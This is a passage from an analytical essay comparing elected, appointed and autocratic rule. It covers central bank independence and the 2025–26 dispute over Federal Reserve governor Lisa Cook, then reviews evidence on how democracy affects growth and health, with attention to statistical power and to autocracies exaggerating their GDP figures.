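Vlaicu (2009), in *Executive Performance under Direct and Hierarchical Accountability Structures*, adds a legislature and reaches a different conclusion. Voters elect an assembly, which can appoint and dismiss the executive. Because its members learn the facts sooner than the public, they can let the executive do something unpopular and still punish bad choices. Complexity then hurts elected executives for the opposite reason. Voters are so unsure which policy is right that they leave an elected executive effectively free to do as he likes, while an appointed one still has to satisfy the assembly. In 2004, about 60 per cent of American cities with more than 25,000 residents had this kind of appointed chief executive.

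Vlaicu compares executives' behavior rather than voters' welfare, and the advantage shrinks if voters suspect that the assembly and the executive are colluding. Still, the model shows that a good argument against electing experts need not be an argument for leaving them unaccountable. An appointed railway board that reports to parliament every year can ignore the polls, but it still has to justify a tunnel that costs three times the estimate.

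### Minorities and the limits of discretion

Maskin and Tirole also consider laws that the majority wants and a minority opposes. Suppose such a law usually harms the minority only a little, for a net benefit to society of 10, but sometimes harms it badly, for a net loss of 30. In a referendum the law always passes. If serious harm has a 40 per cent chance, the expected result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6. Suppose instead that a judge decides, drawn from a pool in which half side with the majority, a fifth side with the minority and the rest weigh both groups fairly. The expected result improves to −1.2, because the fair judges block the law when it would do serious harm and the minority's allies always block it. If serious harm has only a 10 per cent chance, the expected result is 6 with a referendum and 5.7 with a judge, because the minority's allies block the law even when it would benefit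 society.

Elected officials who don't pander are the best choice in cases between these extremes. Maskin and Tirole suggest that the US Constitution divides cases roughly this way. When a law touches a constitutional guarantee, a minority is more likely to be in danger, so the case goes to judges with life tenure. This reasoning depends on how the judges are chosen. If a permanent majority like the Protestants of Northern Ireland chose every judge from among its own supporters, the courts would reach the same decisions as a referendum.

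In the model, unelected officials should have less room to act than elected ones. The public may have a safe option, such as leaving the law as it is, whose value everyone knows. The judge in the example is right 70 per cent of the time, so the public should let her choose freely only if the safe option is worth less than 0.70. For a politician who doesn't pander, the limit is 0.71, because her choices also help voters decide whether to keep her. The difference is tiny with these numbers, but the politician's limit is always higher. The US Supreme Court can rule only on cases that others bring to it, whereas Congress sets its own agenda.

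A public that dislikes risk also has a reason to replace unelected officials regularly. If one judge serves both periods, there is a 70 per cent chance of two right decisions and a 30 per cent chance of none. If two judges serve one period each, the average is still 1.4 right decisions, but the chance of none falls to 9 per cent. But every new official takes time to learn the job.

### Why governments gave up control of interest rates

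Central banks became independent for a reason that doesn't appear in Maskin and Tirole's model. Governments have a temptation to break their own promises about inflation, and nobody believes a promise that the government will want to break. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the general problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon turned it into a simple model of inflation in 1983. In one version, the government tries to keep this loss as low as possible:

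loss = *i*²/2 − *b*(*i* − *e*)

Here *i* is inflation, *e* is the inflation that workers and firms expected when they agreed wages, and *b* is the value of the extra jobs that surprise inflation creates. Surprise inflation creates jobs because prices rise while wages stay fixed, which makes hiring cheaper. Let *b* be 4. If the government promises zero inflation and everybody believes it, wages stay low and the government can then raise inflation to 4 per cent. Its loss is 8 − 16 = −8, which is a gain. Workers expect this, so they demand wages that allow for 4 per cent inflation. The government can then do no better than 4 per cent, because keeping to zero would cause unemployment and a loss of 16. The result is 4 per cent inflation, no extra jobs and a loss of 8. If the government had been able to bind itself to zero inflation, the loss would have been zero.

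In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed solving this problem by appointing a central banker who cares less about jobs than the government does. A banker who sets *b* at 2 delivers inflation of 2 per cent, and the public's loss drops from 8 to 2. But such a banker will also do too little to save jobs in a recession, so the ideal banker still gives jobs some weight.

Even a kind and patient government would be tempted to create surprise inflation, so longer terms in office wouldn't remove the temptation by themselves. Abolishing elections wouldn't either, because a dictator also gains from surprise inflation and can sack a central banker who resists.

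### Whether independence lowers inflation

In the best-known early test, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared rich countries from the 1950s to the 1980s. Those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, and they didn't appear to have slower growth or higher unemployment as a result.

The economist Adam Posen replied that the correlation might not be causal. Countries with a powerful financial sector that opposes inflation tend to get both an independent central bank and low inflation, and West Germany might have had stable prices even without a law making its bank independent. Independence is also difficult to measure. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, the turnover of central bank governors was a better measure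 of independence, since a statute does little if the president dismisses governors anyway. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan pooled dozens of studies in 2010 and found that researchers had selectively published favourable results, but a real effect remained after correcting for this.

The evidence therefore supports a moderate effect of central bank independence on inflation. Brookings' *Balancing the Technocrats* goes further and calls stronger independence the most important institutional reform behind price stability worldwide, but offers no data for the claim. Inflation fell in most of the world during the 1990s for several reasons, including tighter budgets and cheaper imports.

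Inflation has sometimes risen after politicians took back control of monetary policy. UNSW BusinessThink's *The democracy seesaw* cites research by Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, who found that inflation rises by just under ten percentage points on average in the five years after voters elect a populist. Pressure on central banks can't explain all of that rise, because populists often run large deficits as well. In Turkey, President Erdoğan, who wanted low interest rates, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The bank then cut rates while prices were already rising fast, and official inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022.

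Other critics accept that independent banks hold down inflation but object that their policies affect people unequally. Andersen, Johannesen, Jørgensen and Peydró, whose work UNSW BusinessThink also cites, found that lower interest rates brought larger gains to the rich than to the poor, which suggests that monetary policy is not a purely technical matter. The Brookings essay makes a useful distinction between a central bank's tools and its goals. The bank should choose its tools freely, but parliament should decide how much inflation a society will tolerate and how many job losses it will accept to control it. By that standard, the European Central Bank has too much power because it sets its own inflation target.

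### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

A recent US dispute tested how far a central bank's independence depends on other institutions. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) explains that the seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms and that a president can remove them only "for cause". In August 2025, President Trump, who had been demanding lower interest rates, announced that he was removing one of them, Lisa Cook. He accused her of claiming two different homes as her primary residence in mortgage applications in 2021. Cook denies fraud and says that Trump wanted to force the bank to cut rates. No other president has tried to remove a governor in the bank's 113 years.

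On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that Cook could stay for now, because Trump had not given her proper notice or a chance to answer. It did not decide whether the accusation would justify dismissing her. On the same day, PBS's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* reports, the court let presidents fire the heads of other independent agencies at will. When the court first signalled that it would treat the central bank as a special case, Justice Elena Kagan objected. She argued that the bank's independence has the same legal foundations as that of the other agencies, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025).

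Meanwhile the Federal Reserve kept refusing to do what Trump wanted. *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump's Toady* (Kuttner, 2026) describes a 12 to 0 vote in June against the rate cut he was demanding. In September the bank raised rates instead, under Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had appointed chairman that year. *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that Trump then set up a committee of inquiry into Cook. Its three members all work for his administration. *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (ABC News, 2026) reports that by mid-November Cook had refused to appear before the committee, and that her lawyer called it a façade for a decision Trump had already made.

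Warsh's behaviour supports the theory that officials with secure posts will do unpopular things, although it is too early to know whether the rate rise was right. The pursuit of Cook suggests how officials could lose that security. A sensible law has to let a president dismiss a governor "for cause" if she has committed fraud, but a president can use an accusation of fraud as a pretext. If an accusation were enough, a governor who wanted to keep her job would have to please the president, just as a politician in the model has to please voters.

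### Elected and appointed officials side by side

American states and cities fill the same jobs in different ways, so researchers can compare elected with appointed officials under similar laws. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate (2003) studied the commissioners who regulate electricity companies. As Maskin and Tirole report, households pay lower prices in states that elect these regulators. Besley and Coate argue that a governor who appoints regulators wins or loses on taxes, schools and crime, so he can choose someone who suits the power companies with little risk to his own election. When regulators have their own election, voters judge them mainly on electricity prices.

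This is a clear gain for accountability, at least in the short run. But a power company that earns less may spend less on cables and power stations, and customers won't notice until the supply fails years later. We can't tell from prices alone whether elected regulators were protecting consumers from overcharging or pandering to them and neglecting the grid.

City treasurers, who manage a town's cash and debt, provide evidence on the other side. Alexander Whalley (2013) estimated that appointing treasurers instead of electing them reduced California cities' borrowing costs by 13 to 23 per cent. This fits Maskin and Tirole's account of technical work. Few voters know whether their city refinanced its bonds at the right moment, so elections give treasurers little reason to master the subject and do little to help voters choose someone who has already mastered it.

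Results for judges are harder to interpret. Besley and Abigail Payne found that workers file more employment-discrimination charges in states where judges must seek re-election, and the fewest where judges serve for life. They think elected judges are more generous with damages. Elected judges may be pandering to employees, who outnumber employers, or secure judges may be too hard on workers. Maskin and Tirole also cite research by Henning Bohn and Robert Inman, and by Andrew Hanssen, suggesting that elected judges are more independent than appointed ones. A judge who doesn't face voters may still depend on the governor who appointed her.

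These comparisons suggest dividing work between elected and unelected officials by how much of it voters can see. Voters get an electricity bill every month, but they would have to search their city's accounts to find the interest it pays on its bonds. A railway involves both kinds of work, since passengers notice the fares and delays but not whether the city could have borrowed the money more cheaply.

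### Why majorities give power away and take it back

Gabriele Gratton and Jacob Edenhofer, who describe their model in ProMarket, think majorities give power to technocrats as insurance against losing the next election. Politicians rarely give up power just because experts would use it better. In Gratton and Edenhofer's example, policy A gives 60 voters 11 each and the other 40 nothing, while policy B gives all 100 voters 10 each. A majority vote selects A, which produces 660 in total. Technocrats who maximise total welfare would select B, which produces 1,000.

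The 60 people in the majority each give up only 1 if they let technocrats decide. Suppose they fear losing their majority, and that the new majority would choose a policy that gives them nothing. Keeping control is then worth 11 multiplied by their chance of staying in the majority, while delegating is worth a certain 10. They should delegate unless they think that chance is above 91 per cent.

Delegation to experts can follow three patterns. If majorities change often and expert decisions favour different groups at different times, every majority accepts the arrangement and it lasts. If one group expects to stay in power, or the important issues keep changing, nobody delegates much. If majorities are moderately secure and the experts keep favouring the same side, one majority delegates and the next takes the power back.

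Gratton and Edenhofer apply this to Germany's "debt brake", a 2009 constitutional rule limiting the federal government's structural borrowing to 0.35 per cent of GDP. Both large parties supported it. In late 2023 the Constitutional Court interpreted the rule strictly and wrecked the budget of a coalition led by the Social Democrats, who then began to press for reform. Parliament loosened the rule in March 2025 to allow more defence spending and a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects. The debt brake was meant to protect future taxpayers, but it had also made it harder to borrow for railways and bridges they would use, so putting a policy beyond the reach of today's voters doesn't guarantee that it will serve future citizens well.

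British climate policy may be moving the same way. Under the Climate Change Act of 2008, an expert committee proposes limits on emissions, which governments must set twelve years ahead. In 2011, during austerity, David Cameron's coalition considered ignoring the committee's advice but decided not to. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act.

Gratton and Edenhofer argue that such bodies can lose public support even when they succeed, because policies that are best overall may still disappoint a majority. They also argue that stronger checks can backfire, since voters may take a chance on a would-be autocrat if they believe the courts will restrain him. But they assume that technocrats maximise welfare, which they admit is perhaps too optimistic. Voters may also turn against experts who have failed. The Brookings essay notes that regulators' mistakes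 contributed to the financial crisis of 2008, and anger about that can be explained without a theory of insurance. The two explanations call for different remedies, since a committee that is unpopular despite being right needs better allies, while one that was wrong needs new members or fewer responsibilities.

### Why the results do not extend to autocracies

Unlike an autocrat, every official in this section holds a narrow mandate that an elected legislature can revoke. In Maskin and Tirole's model, the public should give unelected officials less discretion than elected ones. This counts against autocracy, because an autocrat has more discretion than either. Maskin and Tirole also assume that nobody can evade the constitution, so the judge in their model decides only what she has the authority to decide and leaves after two periods.

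The value of *π*, the chance that an official shares citizens' interests, would also be different for a general who takes power in a coup. Presidents and legislators can question a candidate for the central bank about her record before appointing her, and voters can punish them for choosing badly, but nobody screens the general on the public's behalf. If his *π* were 0.4, the formula 2*π* would give 0.80 right decisions out of two, compared with 1.10 from a referendum of poorly informed voters.

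## How democracies and autocracies compare on growth and health

Economists can compare how people have fared under different governments, though nobody can directly observe how likely a ruler is to share citizens' interests. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. In its raw averages, annual income per person was $8,149 in democracies and $2,074 in other countries, and child deaths per 1,000 births were 33 and 77 respectively.

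These averages are very weak evidence about the effects of elections. Sweden differs from Chad in its climate, history, schools and neighbours as well as in how it chooses governments. Wealth may also protect democracy instead of resulting from it. The political scientist Adam Przeworski and colleagues found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. If rich countries keep their elections and poor ones lose them to coups, democracies will be richer on average even if elections do not raise income.

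Admirers of autocracy make a similar mistake when they compare China's growth with Italy's. A poor country can grow quickly under any form of government by adopting machines and methods that richer countries already use.

Comparing a country with itself over time avoids some of these problems. South Korea had the same coastline and neighbours before and after 1987, when it began to elect its presidents freely, so neither can explain a change in its growth. But Acemoglu and colleagues found that income usually dips just before a country democratises. Suppose a recession cuts income from 100 to 94, protesters bring down the dictator, and three years later income is back at 100. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the new democracy would appear to have raised income by about 6 per cent, even if the economy would have recovered under the dictator.

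### Income after a country democratises

Acemoglu and colleagues deal with the dip by predicting each country's income partly from its income in the previous four years. Their equation, leaving out random error, is:

*y*<sub>t</sub> = *βD*<sub>t</sub> + *γ*₁*y*<sub>t−1</sub> + *γ*₂*y*<sub>t−2</sub> + *γ*₃*y*<sub>t−3</sub> + *γ*₄*y*<sub>t−4</sub> + *a* + *d*<sub>t</sub>

Here *y* is the logarithm of income per person, and *D* is 1 if the country is a democracy that year and 0 if not. The term *a* covers everything about the country that never changes, and *d*<sub>t</sub> covers shocks that hit all countries in the same year. The first-year gain from democracy, *β*, is estimated at 0.787 per cent. The four *γ* terms add up to 0.963, so most of each year's gain carries over into the next. If the country stays democratic, the gains eventually accumulate to 0.787/(1 − 0.963), or about 21 per cent.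 After 25 years, income per person is about 17 per cent higher than it would have been without democracy.

A small error in the estimated carry-over makes a large difference to the long-run gain. With the same first-year gain, a carry-over of 0.953 would give a long-run gain of 17 per cent, and 0.973 would give 29 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the long-run gain is about 7 to 35 per cent.

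A second method, which doesn't depend on the carry-over, compares countries that democratised with autocracies whose incomes had followed a similar path over the previous four years. The income gap between them is 2 to 4 per cent in the first five years but reaches about 24 per cent after twenty.

Both methods would mislead if something else, such as a growing middle class, brought first democracy and then prosperity. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore use an instrument, a factor that affects a country's income only by changing its chance of becoming a democracy. Democratisation tends to spread through regions in waves, as it did in Latin America in the 1980s and eastern Europe after 1989, so they use the share of democracies among a country's regional neighbours that started the period under the same type of regime. In their preferred version, they estimate that democratisation raises income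 by about 25 per cent after 25 years, though with a wide margin of error.

Regional waves of democratisation may also affect income in ways unrelated to democracy. The collapse of Soviet power brought elections to Poland, but it also opened western markets to Polish firms. When Acemoglu and colleagues control for regional trends, trade, income and unrest, their estimates of democracy's long-run effect on income range from 25 to 42 per cent. This makes a purely regional explanation less likely, but the estimates are too imprecise to settle the size of the effect.

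In the same study, Acemoglu and colleagues found that investment, schooling and health care tended to rise after a country democratised, although they consider this evidence less clear-cut than their results on income. If elections deterred long-term investment, investment and schooling should have fallen.

### Why the gain may be smaller

The equation assumes that every country gets the same benefit from democracy. Using the same data, Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness*, lets the benefit differ between countries. He first uses 38 countries that never democratised to identify shocks common to many economies. He then estimates what democracy added in 61 countries that changed regime, allowing each to respond differently to those shocks. The average long-run gain is about 10 per cent. The gain varies a good deal, but Eberhardt finds no evidence that only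 rich countries benefit.

Eberhardt also tested how much each result depends on particular observations by removing either the countries with the shortest records or the most recent years. Acemoglu and colleagues' instrument-based result lost statistical significance once he had removed between 3 and 7 per cent of the observations. His own remained significant until he had removed a third or more. His estimate of 10 per cent is still within the range of 7 to 35 per cent around theirs, so the two estimates differ less than they first appear to. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) also lets the effect vary by country. Its estimates are close to the original ones but, unlike them, are not statistically significant.

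Part of democracy's effect on growth may come from better relations with other countries. In *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth*, Fan (2025) scored 373,020 events, from trade agreements to wars, to track each country's relations with 24 major nations since 1960. Countries that democratise move closer to the United States and western Europe, and better relations with the major nations usually precede faster growth. Fan estimates that democracy raises income by about 21 per cent after two decades, or about 14 per cent after accounting for foreign relations.

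Citizens of a new democracy are richer even if some of the gain comes from extra trade with a friendlier United States. But that part of the gain should be subtracted when assessing the argument for insulated rule, which is about how rulers behave when voters can't remove them. The extra trade isn't evidence about that.

Sanctions raise the same difficulty, since foreign governments impose them mostly on autocracies. *Estimating causal effects of sanctions impacts* (2023) describes research in which sanctions cut growth by around 2.8 percentage points in the first two years, with no sign of recovery after they ended. Another study it reviews found that UN sanctions reduced growth when they took effect, while vetoed proposals for sanctions had no meaningful relationship with growth. This makes it less likely that bad policies caused both the sanctions and the slump. So some autocracies may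 grow slowly partly because other countries punish them. But if a ruler attracted the sanctions by invading a neighbour, the lost growth is one of the costs of his rule, and a study that controls for sanctions will leave it out.

### When a democracy loses its elections

Adopting insulated rule would often mean giving up existing elections, so the closest evidence comes from democracies that became autocracies. Imai, Kim and Wang re-examined data from Acemoglu and colleagues, comparing each country that changed regime with countries that had similar economies and the same political history over the previous four years. They found that becoming a democracy had almost no effect on income in the following five years. In the years after a democracy became an autocracy, income per person was 5 to 8 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. They conclude that the apparent benefit of democracy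 comes from the harm of losing it.

Five years is too short to test a gain that builds up over twenty years, so the result for new democracies doesn't contradict the earlier study. The result for countries that lost democracy is harder for advocates of insulated rule to dismiss. Judging by past cases, soldiers who suspend elections to build railways would first have to make up a loss larger than the gain from most railways. An orderly handover to a competent planning authority might do less damage than a coup, but there are too few cases to know.

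### Governments between the two types

Many governments hold elections that the opposition can contest but rarely wins. In *The Political U*, Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026) call these hybrid regimes and use three ratings of political freedom (Polity, V-Dem and Freedom House) to separate them from full democracies and full autocracies. Their data cover about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024. In their preferred estimate, a permanent move from a hybrid regime to democracy eventually raises income by 24 per cent, and a move to full autocracy by 18 per cent.

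The 6-point gap between democracy and autocracy is much smaller than the margin of error on either figure, so the study can't show which does better. Autocracy's advantage over hybrids is also uncertain. It falls to 8 per cent, which is not statistically significant, under a second method that corrects a known bias in equations of this kind. Democracy's advantage over hybrids is still 19 per cent under that method.

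Campos and colleagues use Olson's bandit theory to explain why hybrid regimes perform poorly. In their account, several rival groups can take what they want from the economy, but none is secure enough to care about the economy's future, and voters are too weak to stop them. Hybrids last almost 15 years on average, so the disruption of regime change cannot explain all of their poor performance.

Nearly half of the country-years that Acemoglu and colleagues class as non-democratic are hybrids by this classification, so part of the 20 per cent gain they found may come from leaving a hybrid regime. Democratising is also riskier than it looks from the average. Only 7 of the 433 regime changes that Campos and colleagues identified went straight from full autocracy to full democracy. Countries that left autocracy tended to lose income unless they became full democracies within five years. Some may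 have managed this because their economies were doing well, a bias Campos and colleagues acknowledge.

Freedom House rates Singapore "partly free" and Polity places it near the middle of its scale, so these rules classify it as a hybrid. This is also awkward for admirers of Lee Kuan Yew, because it puts the most famous success of insulated rule in the group with the worst average.

### Growth since 2000

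Most of this evidence comes from the twentieth century, but Narita (2025), in *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century*, finds that democracy slowed growth from 2001 to 2019. An increase of one standard deviation in a country's democracy score, roughly the difference between Mexico and Denmark, lowered annual growth by 2.2 percentage points. Narita links the slower growth to populism and protectionism, which rose more in democracies, and to weaker trade and investment.

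The study compares countries instead of following them through a change of regime, so its conclusions about cause depend on its five instruments. One is the death rate of European settlers in former colonies. Where settlers survived, they tended to set up institutions that limited the government's power, and those countries are more democratic today. The other instruments are population density in the 1500s, legal tradition, the share of people who speak a European language, and the presence of certain crops and minerals. All five give similar results.

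The instruments may also share a flaw. Colonial history shaped schools, trade and wealth as well as politics, and countries that were already rich had less room to catch up after 2000. Narita controls for initial income and allows for some instruments being invalid, but no test can rule out a problem common to all of them. The effect is also suspiciously large. Growth rates across the 159 countries had a standard deviation of only 1.8 points, so a moderate difference in democracy would have to change growth by more than growth usually differs between countries. Narita also measures growth in total output rather than output per person, and populations have grown quickly in many autocracies.

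Narita again found that growth tended to be lower in countries that became more democratic, but the data were too weak to show that democracy was the cause. The study is a good reason not to assume that a pattern from 1960 to 2010 still holds, but it is weaker evidence that elections now slow growth. Narita also found that income inequality, carbon emissions and energy use grew more slowly in democracies, but so did life satisfaction, so the overall effect on welfare would depend on how much weight each deserves.

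### How small an effect the data can reveal

There are fewer than 200 countries, and most change regime once or twice in a century, if at all. With so few changes to examine, a study can easily miss a real effect by chance. A study's statistical power is the probability that it will find a statistically significant effect if a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent.

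Doucette (2024), in *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, used simulations to measure how reliably the standard method detects an effect of democracy on income. He paired the actual income history of each of about 180 countries since 1800 with the political history of another country chosen at random. This removed any true link between the two while keeping the slumps, trends and rare regime changes that make real data hard to analyse. He then added an artificial benefit of democracy and checked whether the standard method detected it, repeating the exercise ten thousand times for each size of benefit.

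The method detected democracy's effect 80 per cent of the time only if democracy made countries at least about 16 per cent richer. With data for only 75 countries, that threshold rose to 24 per cent. If the true benefit is 10 per cent, a study of the full sample would detect it only about 40 per cent of the time.

Low statistical power also distorts significant results. When the true effect is small, only a study that overestimates it by chance will reach significance. In Doucette's simulations, significant results exaggerated a true benefit of 5 per cent by 250 per cent on average. When the true benefit was 2.5 per cent or less, a fair share of the significant results wrongly suggested that democracy made countries poorer.

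This weakens the claims of both sides. The 20 per cent gain that some defenders of democracy quote is probably too high, especially if journals prefer striking results. Doucette ran 2,400 versions of the standard analysis, with different measures, periods and regions, and found an average gain of about 9 per cent, close to Eberhardt's 10. Sceptics have often pointed to studies that found no significant effect, but those studies could easily have missed a gain as large as a permanent tenth of national income.

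The evidence is weakest on which countries suit which system. Lee Kuan Yew held that democracy should wait until a country has developed. Testing this requires comparing democracy's effect in poor and rich countries, which takes much more data than measuring its average effect. In Doucette's simulations, studies had less than an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference even when democracy raised incomes by 32 per cent in one group and had no effect in the other. Acemoglu and colleagues' finding that the benefit doesn't depend on a country's level of development therefore doesn't refute Lee, but his followers have no better evidence in his favour.

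Doucette's 16 per cent threshold applies to the standard method, which ignores past income. When he adds the previous year's income, the threshold becomes about half a percentage point of extra growth a year. The first-year gain of 0.787 per cent in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* is above that, so low statistical power casts more doubt on the size of the result than on its direction.

Pooling many studies adds less evidence than their number suggests, because most of them analyse the same countries over the same decades. *Does democracy cause growth?* (Colagrossi, Rossignoli and Maggioni, 2020) pooled 2,047 regressions from 188 studies and found a positive effect, about a third as strong as that of human capital, meaning people's education and skills. *The Democracy–Growth Nexus Revisited* (Iwasaki, 2026) pooled 1,841 estimates from 98 studies published since 2000. The partial correlation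 between democracy and growth averaged between 0.019 and 0.033, even smaller than the correlation Philips found between elections and government spending. Iwasaki found signs that researchers selectively publish favourable results, but the association stayed positive under several methods of correcting for this.

A correlation this small means that democracy explains very little of why some countries grow faster than others in a given period. The effect could still matter, because a fraction of a percentage point of growth a year is hard to see among booms and recessions but adds up over decades.

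### Growth that autocracies report but may not have had

All these studies depend on national accounts, which governments compile themselves. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, checked these accounts against satellite records of light at night. Towns and roads usually get brighter as an economy grows, and a ruler can't easily fake that. Martinez compared 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. His main estimate is that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7 per cent.

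To test whether autocracies' economies simply produce less light for the same output, Martinez took many differences between countries into account. The gap was wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate or fewer people could stop them, which suggests that exaggeration is a cause. He also explains in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* that autocracies report foreign trade fairly accurately, since trading partners keep their own records. They mostly exaggerate public investment and government consumption, which outsiders cannot verify. Public investment includes railways, dams and most other long-term projects, so official figures are especially weak evidence that autocrats invest well.

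If a country reports growth of 2.7 per cent a year when the true rate is 2 per cent, its economy will appear to have grown by 70 per cent after twenty years instead of 49 per cent, and its income will look 15 per cent higher than it is. That is about as large as the benefit of democracy that researchers are trying to measure. If new democracies stop exaggerating, their measured growth will fall even when their real growth doesn't, so studies that rely on official figures may underestimate what democracy adds. This bias can't explain Narita's result, however, because he found a similar effect when he used night lights in place of official growth rates.

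### The autocratic gamble

Averages also don't show how much autocracies differ from one another. The table gives Millemaci and colleagues' figures for growth from 1960 to 2019 in countries that kept the same type of regime. The last two rows are calculated from those figures, assuming that growth rates follow a bell curve.

| | Stable democracies | Stable autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean growth per year | 2.37% | 1.40% |
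| Standard deviation | 1.83 | 3.44 |
| Implied share of cases with growth above 5% | 8% | 15% |
| Implied share of cases with a shrinking economy | 10% | 34% |

Fabio Monteforte and Jonathan Temple (2020) call this wider spread the autocratic gamble. Very fast growth is about twice as common under autocracy, which gives its admirers many examples to cite, but decline is more than three times as common. A risk-averse person should prefer the democratic growth record, which has a higher average and a smaller spread.

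Even for someone indifferent to risk, these figures don't favour autocracy once growth is compounded. If each country kept its own growth rate for twenty years, average income would reach 1.70 times its starting level in the democracies and 1.64 times in the autocracies, although a few decades of very fast growth can outweigh many failures. In practice, growth rates don't persist that reliably, which further weakens the case for gambling on autocracy.

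Exaggerated statistics can't account for the whole spread. If every autocracy overstated its growth by 35 per cent, correcting for this would lower the mean to about 1.0 and the standard deviation to about 2.5, still well above the democratic figure. But the figures don't prove that autocratic rule causes the rest of the spread. Many autocracies depend on oil, whose price swings widely, and others are poor countries where one bad harvest or a civil war can wreck the economy.

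In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident after the Second World War, to isolate the effect that leaders have on growth. Elections and coups often happen because of the economy, but heart attacks and plane crashes usually don't. If leaders make no difference, growth should change no more after such deaths than at other times.

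Jones and Olken found that growth changed by more than chance would explain after autocrats died, rising in some countries and falling in others, but they detected no change after elected leaders died. The effect was strongest where no party or legislature limited the ruler. Overall, they estimate that a leader who is one standard deviation better raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

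The results of autocracy therefore depend partly on one person. Fewer people can obstruct an autocrat than a prime minister, so a capable autocrat can do more good and an incompetent one more harm. This supports the claim that insulation makes boldness possible, but it offers no way of getting a capable ruler. William Easterly and Steven Pennings add that growth during a leader's time in office is a poor measure of the leader's contribution, because so much of it comes from luck and circumstances. Fast growth doesn't prove good intentions either, which is why Millemaci and colleagues built a separate index of long-term benevolence.

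### Health

Health is a more direct measure of welfare than income, and living longer benefits people whichever theory of well-being is correct. Health also helps show whether a government plans for the long term, because spending on clinics and tobacco control may take decades to reduce heart disease.

In a 2019 study in *The Lancet*, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues examined 170 countries from 1980 to 2016. They focused on adults and excluded deaths from HIV, because foreign donors pay for much of the care that children and HIV patients receive in poor countries. Ten years after a country became a democracy, life expectancy at age 15 was on average 3 per cent higher than in similar countries that had stayed autocratic. A country's experience of democracy accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation over time in its deaths from cardiovascular disease, 18 per cent for transport injuries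 and 17 per cent for tuberculosis. Democracy explained more of the variation than income did for cardiovascular disease, cancer and transport injuries.

Heart disease attracts little foreign aid and requires years of ordinary care, so patients depend on their own government. Bollyky and colleagues suggest that free and fair elections make governments more responsive to such needs. This counts against the view that voters reject policies that are slow to show results. The study is observational, though, and countries that democratised may have improved their hospitals for other reasons, such as closer ties with richer neighbours.

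The best evidence on child health comes from comparisons within families. Masayuki Kudamatsu (2012) used surveys from sub-Saharan Africa to compare babies born to the same mother before and after her country democratised in the 1990s, which removes differences between families, such as the mother's background. Infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, about 12 per cent of its average level. Kudamatsu found no such fall where the old dictator had allowed multiparty elections and won them, which suggests that holding elections matters less than being able to replace the ruler.

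Michael Ross (2006) argues in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* that many comparisons between countries exaggerate democracy's benefits for children because they leave out autocracies that publish too few economic statistics, some of which have done well on health. When Ross filled in the missing data, he found that democracy had little or no effect on infant and child mortality. Kudamatsu largely avoids this problem by comparing siblings, but his results cover only one region, where very high mortality left more room for improvement.

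Countries that lose democratic freedoms seem to make slower progress on health. Simon Wigley and colleagues (2020) studied 17 countries that became more autocratic from the 2000s onwards, and used a weighted mix of other countries to estimate how each would otherwise have fared. Over ten years, their health systems' coverage of essential care improved by about 12 per cent, compared with an estimated 20 per cent without the political change. Because health was still improving, their citizens might not have noticed the loss.

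The main evidence on the other side comes from the Covid pandemic. Narita estimates that from 2020 to 2022 a one-standard-deviation increase in democracy caused 22.4 more excess deaths per 100,000 people, about a quarter of the average. He attributes this mainly to weaker and narrower restrictions at the start of the pandemic rather than slower decisions. These estimates use the same historical instruments as his growth results, so they have the same weaknesses. They also depend on death records, which many autocracies keep badly or withhold.

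Narita's study period also ends just as China's restrictions did. The government abandoned its zero-Covid policy in December 2022, when many of the elderly had not had a booster vaccination. A study in *JAMA Network Open* estimated that 1.87 million more people than usual died there in the following two months, or about 130 per 100,000. China's strict controls had kept deaths very low for almost three years, so its total may still compare well with that of the United States. But a count that stops in 2022 leaves out many of the deaths that followed the end of the policy.

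## Whether caring for citizens and acting boldly are separable

People who admire Singapore's housing or China's railways usually want a government that can commit to a huge project and finish it. They also want it to care about anyone whose home is in the way, and they don't want the jailed opponents or censored newspapers that came with those projects. Premise 4 of the case for insulated rule is similar: rulers freed from elections will be bolder and will still govern for citizens.

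Boldness here means being willing to make large long-term bets and able to carry them out over objections. Benevolence means how much a government values citizens' welfare as an end in itself. Calling the two separable can mean three things. The conceptual claim is that a government can have either trait without the other. The stronger, causal claim is that the institutions that make a government bold don't affect its benevolence. The practical claim is that one country can copy another's boldness without copying its politics. The case for insulated rule depends on the causal claim, but its defenders often cite examples that establish only the conceptual one.

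### Governments of all four kinds

| | Gives citizens' welfare a lot of weight | Gives citizens' welfare little weight |
|---|---|---|
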